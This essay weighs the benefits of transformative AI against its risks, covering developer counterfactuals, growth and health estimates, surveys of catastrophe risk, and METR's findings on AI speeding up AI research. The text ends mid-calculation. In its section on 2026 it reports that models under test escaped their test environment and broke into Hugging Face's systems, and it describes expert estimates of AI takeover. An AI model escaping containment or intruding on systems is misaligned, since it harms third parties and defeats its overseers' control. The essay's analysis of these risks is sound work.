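# Do the benefits of transformative AI outweigh its risks, and how much does one developer's choice change the total?

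## What is being weighed, and against what alternative?

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies, most prominently in the United States and China, are competing to build increasingly capable systems, and many of the people building them expect both very large benefits and a risk of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) expressed hope that AI will defeat most major diseases within a decade and sharply raise economic growth. The dangers he lists include losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he is well informed but also has a stake in the answer.

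Economists, philosophers and forecasters have tried to measure such gains and losses on one scale. They disagree about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and about values, such as whether people not yet born count. Much of the disagreement, however, comes from people using the same words to answer different questions, and that part can be cleared up before anyone estimates a probability.

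### The technology and the single developer

"Should anyone be building this?" and "should this company be building it?" sound alike. An answer to the former is a total verdict: whether the world does better with transformative AI being developed, by everyone together, than under a stated alternative. An answer to the latter depends on a marginal effect, the difference one developer's choice makes to the outcome after everyone else has responded to it. Write W for how well things go for the world and E for the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Then:

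- Total verdict: the sign of E[W if everyone develops] − E[W under the alternative]
- Marginal effect of developer *i*: E[W if *i* takes part] − E[W if *i* stays out], with the others free to react in both cases

The world subtracted in the upper line may contain no transformative AI, but the one subtracted in the lower line usually does, because the other developers are still working on it. The two results need not have the same sign, so there are four possible combinations.

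| | This developer's participation improves the outcome | This developer's participation worsens the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Beneficial overall** | The technology is worth having, and a careful firm makes it safer | The technology is worth having, but this firm cuts corners or makes its rivals hurry |
| **Harmful overall** | The world would do better without it, but others will build it anyway and one careful firm limits the damage | The world would do better without it, and this firm makes the damage likelier or brings it closer |

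*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, late November 2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He believes that developers can build AI safely, and he separately claims that a company run on the principles of Anthropic, his own company, could lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". This second claim is about Anthropic's marginal effect, and it explicitly takes a world without Anthropic as the alternative. He expects that effect to come through a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices oblige others to copy them. In his main example, Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and Amodei reports that those companies then take much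 more interest in the practice.

A technology can be beneficial while a developer's participation is harmful (top right), even if nobody is reckless. A firm with good safeguards may still release systems so capable that its competitors shorten their own testing to keep up. Amodei concedes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Even a careful company's marginal effect therefore includes at least one benefit and one harm. He thinks Anthropic's record shows a net benefit. It is hard to see how the record alone could show this, since nobody can observe the same six years without Anthropic, and the recruitment story is evidence only of the benefit.

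People most often overlook the combination in the bottom left. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values it wants its models to have. According to Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026), the company wrote in it that AI is possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and argued that safety-focused developers should build powerful AI because it is coming regardless. This argument doesn't depend on the benefits of transformative AI outweighing its risks. Someone who believes humanity would be better off without transformative AI could accept every step of the argument, work at a careful developer, and still consistently campaign for a worldwide halt.

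Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, comes close to the bottom right in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic, by racing to the top, also induces others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He considers Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate", so in his view rivals who copy it gain little protection while everyone moves faster. He and Amodei agree that Anthropic both spreads its safety standard and speeds up the race, but they disagree about how good that standard is.

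Marginal effects also do not add up to the total. Suppose five companies are building the same thing and the remaining four would fully make up for any one that left. Each company then has a marginal effect of about zero, and yet the five together produce the entire outcome, good or bad. "Our leaving would change nothing" can be true of every developer in turn and still tell us nothing about whether the technology is a good idea. (How completely rivals do replace a company that withdraws is an empirical matter, and a disputed one.)

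### The vocabulary of the weighing

Expected value, the E in the expressions above, is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that wins £20 nine times in ten and otherwise loses £100 has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = £8. A counterfactual is what would happen under a different choice. If a company cancels a model and a rival releases an equally capable one three months later, the cancellation has only delayed that level of capability by three months.

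Existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, dominates most of these calculations. A pandemic with no survivors would qualify, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be horrific, but it would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

Health economists use quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, to measure longer lives and better lives on the same scale. One QALY is a year in full health, so ten years at 70% of full quality count as seven QALYs. Discounting gives less weight to benefits the later they arrive. At 3% a year, a benefit worth 100 today counts for about 74 if it comes in ten years, and for about 5 if it comes in a hundred. The rate matters a great deal for any choice with effects over centuries, and there is no agreed way to set it.

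On the person-affecting view, only the interests of existing people count, although some versions also count people who will exist whatever we choose. Extinction in 2040 would be terrible on this view because billions of living people would lose the rest of their lives, but the loss of the generations who would have followed would add nothing. Someone who counts those generations will usually consider the loss many times larger, so two people who agree on the probabilities can still reach opposite verdicts on whether the benefits of transformative AI outweigh its risks.

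### Compared with what?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) opened *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. The contrast shows how much the alternative matters. If roulette and the surgery each carry a one-in-six chance of death, a healthy person with 40 years left who plays roulette for no prize can expect 5/6 × 40, or about 33 years. A patient with one year left, who would have 40 if the operation succeeded, can also expect about 33 years from having it. The gamble is the same, but it is foolish for the healthy person, who would have 40 years by declining, and sensible for the patient, who would have only one.

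The fatal condition in Bostrom's comparison is ordinary mortality. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, or some 62 million a year. Bostrom's models count quality-adjusted life years, apply discounting and take a person-affecting stance, and they suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Häggström's *Full speed ahead*, a critical reading, points out that Bostrom reached this conclusion because he found the gains large enough to outweigh a considerable risk of total disaster, not because he decided that extinction is unlikely.

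The surgery comparison is weaker for readers who count future generations. For them the patient is humanity, which is not obviously ill, since new generations have so far replaced the people who die. This makes no difference to readers who hold the person-affecting view. In a note to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online, Bostrom explained that he had set aside the impersonal perspective, which aims to minimise existential risk, and that a judgment of which timeline is best overall would have to include other factors.

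One possible alternative is "no transformative AI, ever", which most people seem to have in mind when they ask whether AI is worth the risk. Medical research would continue in that world, and so would the dangers of war and pandemics, so anyone who uses this alternative needs to explain how that world would develop. Many in the industry think it is unavailable. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, described a "collective fatalism" among developers, the belief that if the invention is possible, somebody will make it sooner or later. Even if that is right, it would still be open when transformative AI is built and who builds it.

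Another comparison is between transformative AI soon and the same AI ten years later. The benefits arrive either way, but waiting harms those who die or suffer in the interval, and the gain from waiting depends on what people do with the time. Amodei's change of mind illustrates this. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for people to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones; he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks people can learn a great deal from today's models, and that even one or two extra years of work on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. A delay would have to achieve such a reduction to be worthwhile, but his view that it could is an expert's judgment rather than a calculation.

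The remaining comparison is with a world in which someone else builds the same AI. Anthropic relies on this comparison in an essay about the United States and China in 2028, which argues that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments would otherwise shape its rules and use the best models for repression. Even if the argument is entirely correct, it shows that one builder is better than another, but not whether either world is better than one in which nobody builds the AI.

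The alternatives are easy to confuse. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or puts AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. These outcomes have different counterfactuals, since humanity goes without the benefits if everyone stops, while authoritarian powers take the lead if only the democracies stop. The sequel also mixes the two. In it, Amodei called a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. The point about authoritarian states applies only to a halt that leaves some of them out. Mowshowitz, taking up a request by the essayist Scott Alexander, therefore wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. A plain answer would be a verdict on whether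 the total benefits of AI outweigh its risks. Mowshowitz presumes that the answer is no, and objects that Amodei has not explained why he thinks safe development is possible.

### Who has to choose, and why 2026

These distinctions had been available for years, but they became urgent in 2026 because developers began to say publicly that AI was speeding up its own development, and because some systems misbehaved outside the laboratory. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

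The same month, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time", that every company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not yet exist. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stressed that this was a request to prepare for coordination, and that people could sign without favouring an immediate slowdown. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded with approval.

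The letter leaves open whether the benefits of transformative AI outweigh its risks. Its claim about a single developer concerns incentives. A company that slows down alone will be worse off, but that does not show that the world would gain nothing. Axios and Martin both describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better for itself by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. Those payoffs cover only the companies, so they don't measure the marginal effect of one developer's choice on everyone.

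Amodei's September essay followed on the 12th, with a plan in three steps:

- Companies give independent evaluators continuing access much like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), on the Argentine news site Infobae, notes that this lets outsiders check what the company does but is not a slowdown, which in the plan always depended on others. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction within hours, and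 that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. By the end of November, Amodei had partly met that challenge. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next large training run and a proposal for binding law, since a single company that ignored voluntary rules could still endanger the public.

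Governments, investors and employees also have decisions to make, and the counterfactual is different for each. A government can bind every developer on its territory, which leaves only rivals abroad to take over the work. Amodei accordingly wrote that the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Investors decide how much restraint costs a company. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the September announcements. An employee can stay, sign a letter or leave. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned that month with a warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Anthropic can hire another researcher, but any estimate of his marginal effect should also include the public attention his departure drew.

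Some critics argue that the companies should not be making this choice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* to a few laboratories in one country agreeing on the rules under an antitrust waiver. His objection would apply even if the agreement lowered the risk, because it concerns who has the right to accept a risk for everyone else.

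## How large might the benefits and the harms be?

Published estimates of what AI could add to yearly economic growth run from less than a tenth of a percentage point to thirty points or more. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from well under 1% to about 50%. Some of the spread in these estimates comes from disagreement about the same future, but much of it arises because some forecasters are picturing a better office tool and others a machine that can do every job, including scientific research.

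### Economic growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu produced the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relied on a standard result called Hulten's theorem: when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average saving on them. His calculation goes like this:

- AI tools can help with about 20% of the work in the American economy.
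- Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use them for about 23% of that work, which is 4.6% of the total.
- Early experiments with AI assistants suggest a saving of about 27% in labour costs. Labour is only a little over half of all costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
- 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

That gain is spread over the whole decade, so it is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then cut the ten-year figure to 0.53%, because the experiments had used tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

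The estimate is now largely out of date, because the experiments behind it tested tools from early 2023 or before. But updating the inputs alone would not produce a forecast of transformative growth. If AI helped with every task in the economy and halved the cost of each, the same formula would give a 50% gain over a decade, or about 4% a year. Even that figure is unreliable, because the formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which is an approximation for small changes. Economists usually reserve the term "explosive growth" for rates above 30% a year, and nobody forecasts such rates by assuming only that AI makes existing work cheaper.

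The models of explosive growth assume that AI also adds workers. In an ordinary economy machines accumulate faster than people do, so each extra machine is worth less than the one before: if capital earns a third of income, doubling it while the workforce stays fixed raises output by only about a quarter. If computers and robots can do everything people do, doubling the machines doubles the workforce too, and output doubles with them. The economy can then grow as fast as it can reinvest:

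growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per unit of capital − wear and tear

As a rough illustration, suppose an economy reinvests 30% of its output, produces output worth a third of its capital each year, and loses 5% of that capital to wear. It grows about 5% a year (0.30 × 0.33 − 0.05). To grow 30% a year, its machines would have to produce output worth more than their own cost every year. So full automation alone gives fast growth, but explosive growth also requires machines to become much cheaper or much better, for instance because AI does the research that improves them.

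Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, built this feedback into its GATE model (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, *GATE*, 2025). In the model, investment in chips and research raises "effective compute", which determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the extra output funds further investment. Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms in one measure. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match a later model using the earlier model's algorithms. If the later model is trained with twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Economic growth in GATE exceeds 30% a year under many settings, but Epoch AI presents the model as a way to explore assumptions, not as a forecast.

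In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) focused on the work that would be left for people. They ranked tasks by how much computation each requires. If there is a most demanding task, computers can eventually do it, output accelerates, and wages rise for a time and then collapse. Wages can keep rising if there are always harder tasks for people to move on to. Their scenarios include full automation within five years, within twenty years, and a business-as-usual case in which it never happens.

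The low and high estimates differ mainly in how much they assume the remaining human tasks hold everything else back. If AI does half the work on a project instantly and people must still do the other half, the project takes half as long, and no further improvement in AI can shorten it. Even if AI did 90% of the tasks in an economy, people could still be waiting for planning permission, power lines and clinical trials. Acemoglu's ten-year horizon largely excludes AI that does science, while GATE assumes that full automation requires only enough computing power. The evidence from 2026 favours GATE on one point, AI's ability to speed up AI research (discussed below). But AI research is only one sector, and probably an unusually easy one to automate because so much of its work is code.

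### Health and length of life

Claims about health also depend on AI doing science. Amodei's hope that AI will defeat most major diseases within a decade goes back to his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In it, he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and suggested that human lifespans might double. He based these figures on his own judgment that AI could make important discoveries about ten times as frequent, but not a hundred times, partly because experiments on living things are slow.

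Researchers have measured much smaller benefits. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening in which AI helped to read the scans. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. The higher detection rate is good evidence that the test is better, but it does not yet show that fewer women die.

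*A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients with a fatal lung disease took either a placebo or a drug that AI had helped to find and design. After twelve weeks, lung capacity had risen by about 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen by about 20 on the placebo. The trial was small and short, and it mainly tested safety. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of trials, which mostly tests safety, and about 40% passed the second, which mostly tests whether a drug works. The first figure is well above the usual rate for that phase, while the second is close to it. On that small early sample, AI had made it easier to design safe molecules but not to predict which ones would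 work.

Amodei was writing about systems more capable than the ones in these trials, so the results don't refute him. They do mean that the large health benefits in the calculations, like the catastrophes, are forecasts about future AI. Even a modest version of what he hopes for would matter a great deal, because about 62 million people die each year and a 1% fall in mortality would prevent about 620,000 of those deaths.

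### Surveys of catastrophe

A probability of catastrophe means little unless we know which event it refers to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no realistic way to regain influence over their future. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, and they warn that evidence for one step towards such an outcome is not evidence for every step. Forecasts have mostly covered extinction alone or extinction and disempowerment together.

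*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The organisers recruited 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The gap narrowed little, despite months of argument and prizes for persuasive reasoning.

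In late 2023, the survey organisation AI Impacts questioned a much larger group of 2,778 researchers, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One question, put to a random subset, asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

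| Who | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts (tournament) | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts (tournament) | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
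| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | about 10% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover if developers build as fast as they can | "something like a coin flip" |

The survey and tournament figures are medians. All of them predate the events of 2026, and the last two rows are one person's opinion about an event that would not necessarily involve extinction.

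### What changed in November 2026

The most important new estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Most of the METR staff on the project believed that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

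Their main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the scores from many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three models that Anthropic had not released. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. On the simplest reading, if the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, Anthropic's pace without that help would be about 1.2.

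Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate of a doubling ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR listed reasons why the estimate might be too high: Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, the index favours tasks whose answers a computer can check, and METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. It also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further recently, which would make the estimate too low.

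Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said publishing it would risk giving others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is a reasonable basis for redacting the evidence, but everyone else must then rely on METR's judgment.

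The staff interviews and polls deserve less weight than the test scores. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR had good reason to treat such answers as hard to interpret. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment from early 2025 in which programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at estimating how long the work would have taken without them. The twelvefold estimate is also compatible with the twofold one. If AI makes 55% of the work twelve times faster and doesn't change the rest, the whole job goes about twice as fast.

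Figures from other sources show the same trend, though less dramatically. OpenAI's own estimate, in *Research acceleration* (2026), is that AI agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code for the systems that serve its models, and OpenAI says people remain central to the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It fitted several curves to past results and checked which best predicted results held back from the fit. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Acceleration from that cause could be a single step up, while acceleration from AI improving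 AI could continue.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added METR's evidence from publicly available models and warned that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July carried a low catastrophic risk, though it did not give a probability. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The worry is about future models, because METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

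Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, drew the more alarming inference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, with each model speeding up work on the next, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation may fail because a company can double its pace once and then be held back by the work AI cannot yet speed up, as in the half-automated project above. A year of doubled progress is evidence that the feedback exists, but not of how long it will last.

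Paul Christiano helped invent the main method of training chatbots on human feedback, later led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking for himself in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he cited METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

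Christiano had defined his terms in the Hinton Lectures earlier that month. The published text, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), describes a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world as humans do now, while anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require it. His figures are consistent only if he considers superintelligence very dangerous. If a takeover this year requires superintelligence, a 10% risk of takeover and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply that superintelligence would lead to takeover about 30% of the time. He puts the risk of takeover significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed, so the implied share must be higher on that path.

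It would be a mistake to read these numbers as the output of a model. Christiano said in the lectures that there is no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to consult, and that any figure expresses somebody's subjective opinion. His time frames are loose too: the published lecture has him seeing meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months, while BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying "six to 18 months". His remarks are best taken as evidence that a well-informed and usually careful person is now seriously worried about the near future. (Some forecasters try to do better by breaking the risk into steps and estimating each.)

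### Harms short of extinction

Misuse is the best-quantified of the lesser harms, but even its estimates come from asking experts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about epidemics of human origin that kill more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, a low minimum because the worst epidemics could kill many millions. The same specialists thought that safeguards could remove most of the increase.

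Economists have data on AI and employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Their first results came before the much more capable agents of 2026, and other causes could explain part of the fall. A wage collapse like the one Korinek and Suh describe would be far larger, but total output would be rising at the same time. Whether that harms society depends mostly on who owns the machines and how governments share out the proceeds.

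The harms from war and concentrated power are much harder to quantify. The tournament's forecasts treated nuclear war as a separate danger from AI, so they do not show how much AI might raise the odds of war. A small group could also use AI to seize power without any system escaping human control. If the group's rule became permanent, that would be an existential catastrophe, and some respondents to the AI Impacts survey may have counted it as "disempowerment" while others thought only of rogue machines. None of the figures above would include a rule that ended after thirty years. Leaving these harms out of a calculation counts them as zero, which is surely too low.

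### How far to trust the numbers

Small changes in wording can change these estimates a great deal. AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely any advance in AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to happen specifically because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. In the same survey, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for machines being able to do every occupation, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

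The format of the answer can matter even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was about 5% when the organisers asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. People without much practice at small probabilities apparently write "5%" to mean "unlikely". Trained forecasters should be less prone to this, but AI researchers have no special training in forecasting.

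The estimates also depend on who is asked and who responds. Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about its future. People who choose a career in studying existential risk tend to have thought it was high beforehand. Superforecasters are less subject to this selection, but they earned their reputation on questions about elections, wars and economies that resolve within a year or two. Assuming that things will continue much as before usually works for such questions, but it would work poorly if AI is about to change everything.

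Both superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament have so far underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 review of the tournament's early questions, found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, while AI experts had given 24.6%. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. But the participants who did best on the short-run questions did not hold systematically different views about long-run risk, so we cannot use short-run accuracy to choose among the tournament's estimates of the probability of extinction.

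People closer to the technology have underestimated it too. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The most famous error in the other direction is Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years, when hospitals still employ them today. Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI will perform on tests and to overestimate how much its use in the world will achieve and how soon. If that pattern holds, it is a reason to expect dangerous capabilities early and economic benefits somewhat late.

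The next year or two also won't do much to show who was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of takeover this year at 10% and another at 1%, and no takeover happens. The first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so someone who had trusted both equally should now trust the first only about 9% less than the second. thezvi makes a similar point about forecasts of an upheaval in 2027, and adds that many people revised their expectations too far after METR's report. A forecaster who says 10% every year will slowly lose credibility if the years keep passing without a takeover.

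The last problem is that explosive growth and the harms Christiano fears involve the same kind of AI. The growth models produce explosive growth only when AI can do nearly all work, including research. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey seem to have seen the connection. About two-thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

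Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI becomes transformative, that catastrophe follows in 15% of those cases, and that it never happens otherwise. The overall risk is then 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%. Comparing that 4.5% with the full benefits of transformative AI understates the danger by more than a factor of three, because the risk is 15% in the futures where those benefits are available. It is equally wrong to compare a 15% risk with Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% gain, since an AI that adds so little to the economy is unlikely to be able to seize power.

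## How much risk of catastrophe would the benefits justify?

If explosive growth and catastrophe would come from the same kind of AI, humanity faces something like a gamble that it can only accept or refuse as a whole. Economists ask how likely disaster would have to be before the gamble stopped being worth taking, a probability called the break-even risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones, gives the best-known answers, which run from about 2% to more than 90% (published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024). They vary so widely because they depend on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer and on whether AI would also lengthen people's lives.

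### The price of a year of life

The calculation needs a common unit for lives and money. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which reflects what people pay to avoid small risks, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000. Jones put annual American consumption at about $40,000 per person, which makes a year of life worth about six years of consumption.

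He writes this ratio as v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the utility, or well-being, a person gets from consuming c for a year, and u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar.

In his simple model, people use a powerful AI for T years. During that time, consumption grows at rate g and humanity has a probability δ of going extinct each year. If humanity survives, consumption stays at its final level forever.

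- Consumption at the end: c = c₀ × e^(gT)
- Chance of surviving: e^(−δT)
- Expected welfare: proportional to e^(−δT) × u(c)

One more year of use costs a fraction δ of expected welfare, because that is the chance of losing everything. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which raises welfare by a fraction g/v(c). The extra year is worthwhile as long as g/v(c) is larger than δ, so the best policy is to keep using the AI until

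v(c) = g/δ

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Suppose the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, so that g/δ is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, since they have less use for extra consumption and more to lose by dying. They should stop when it reaches 10. How rich they are by then depends on their risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. Measuring c in multiples of today's consumption:

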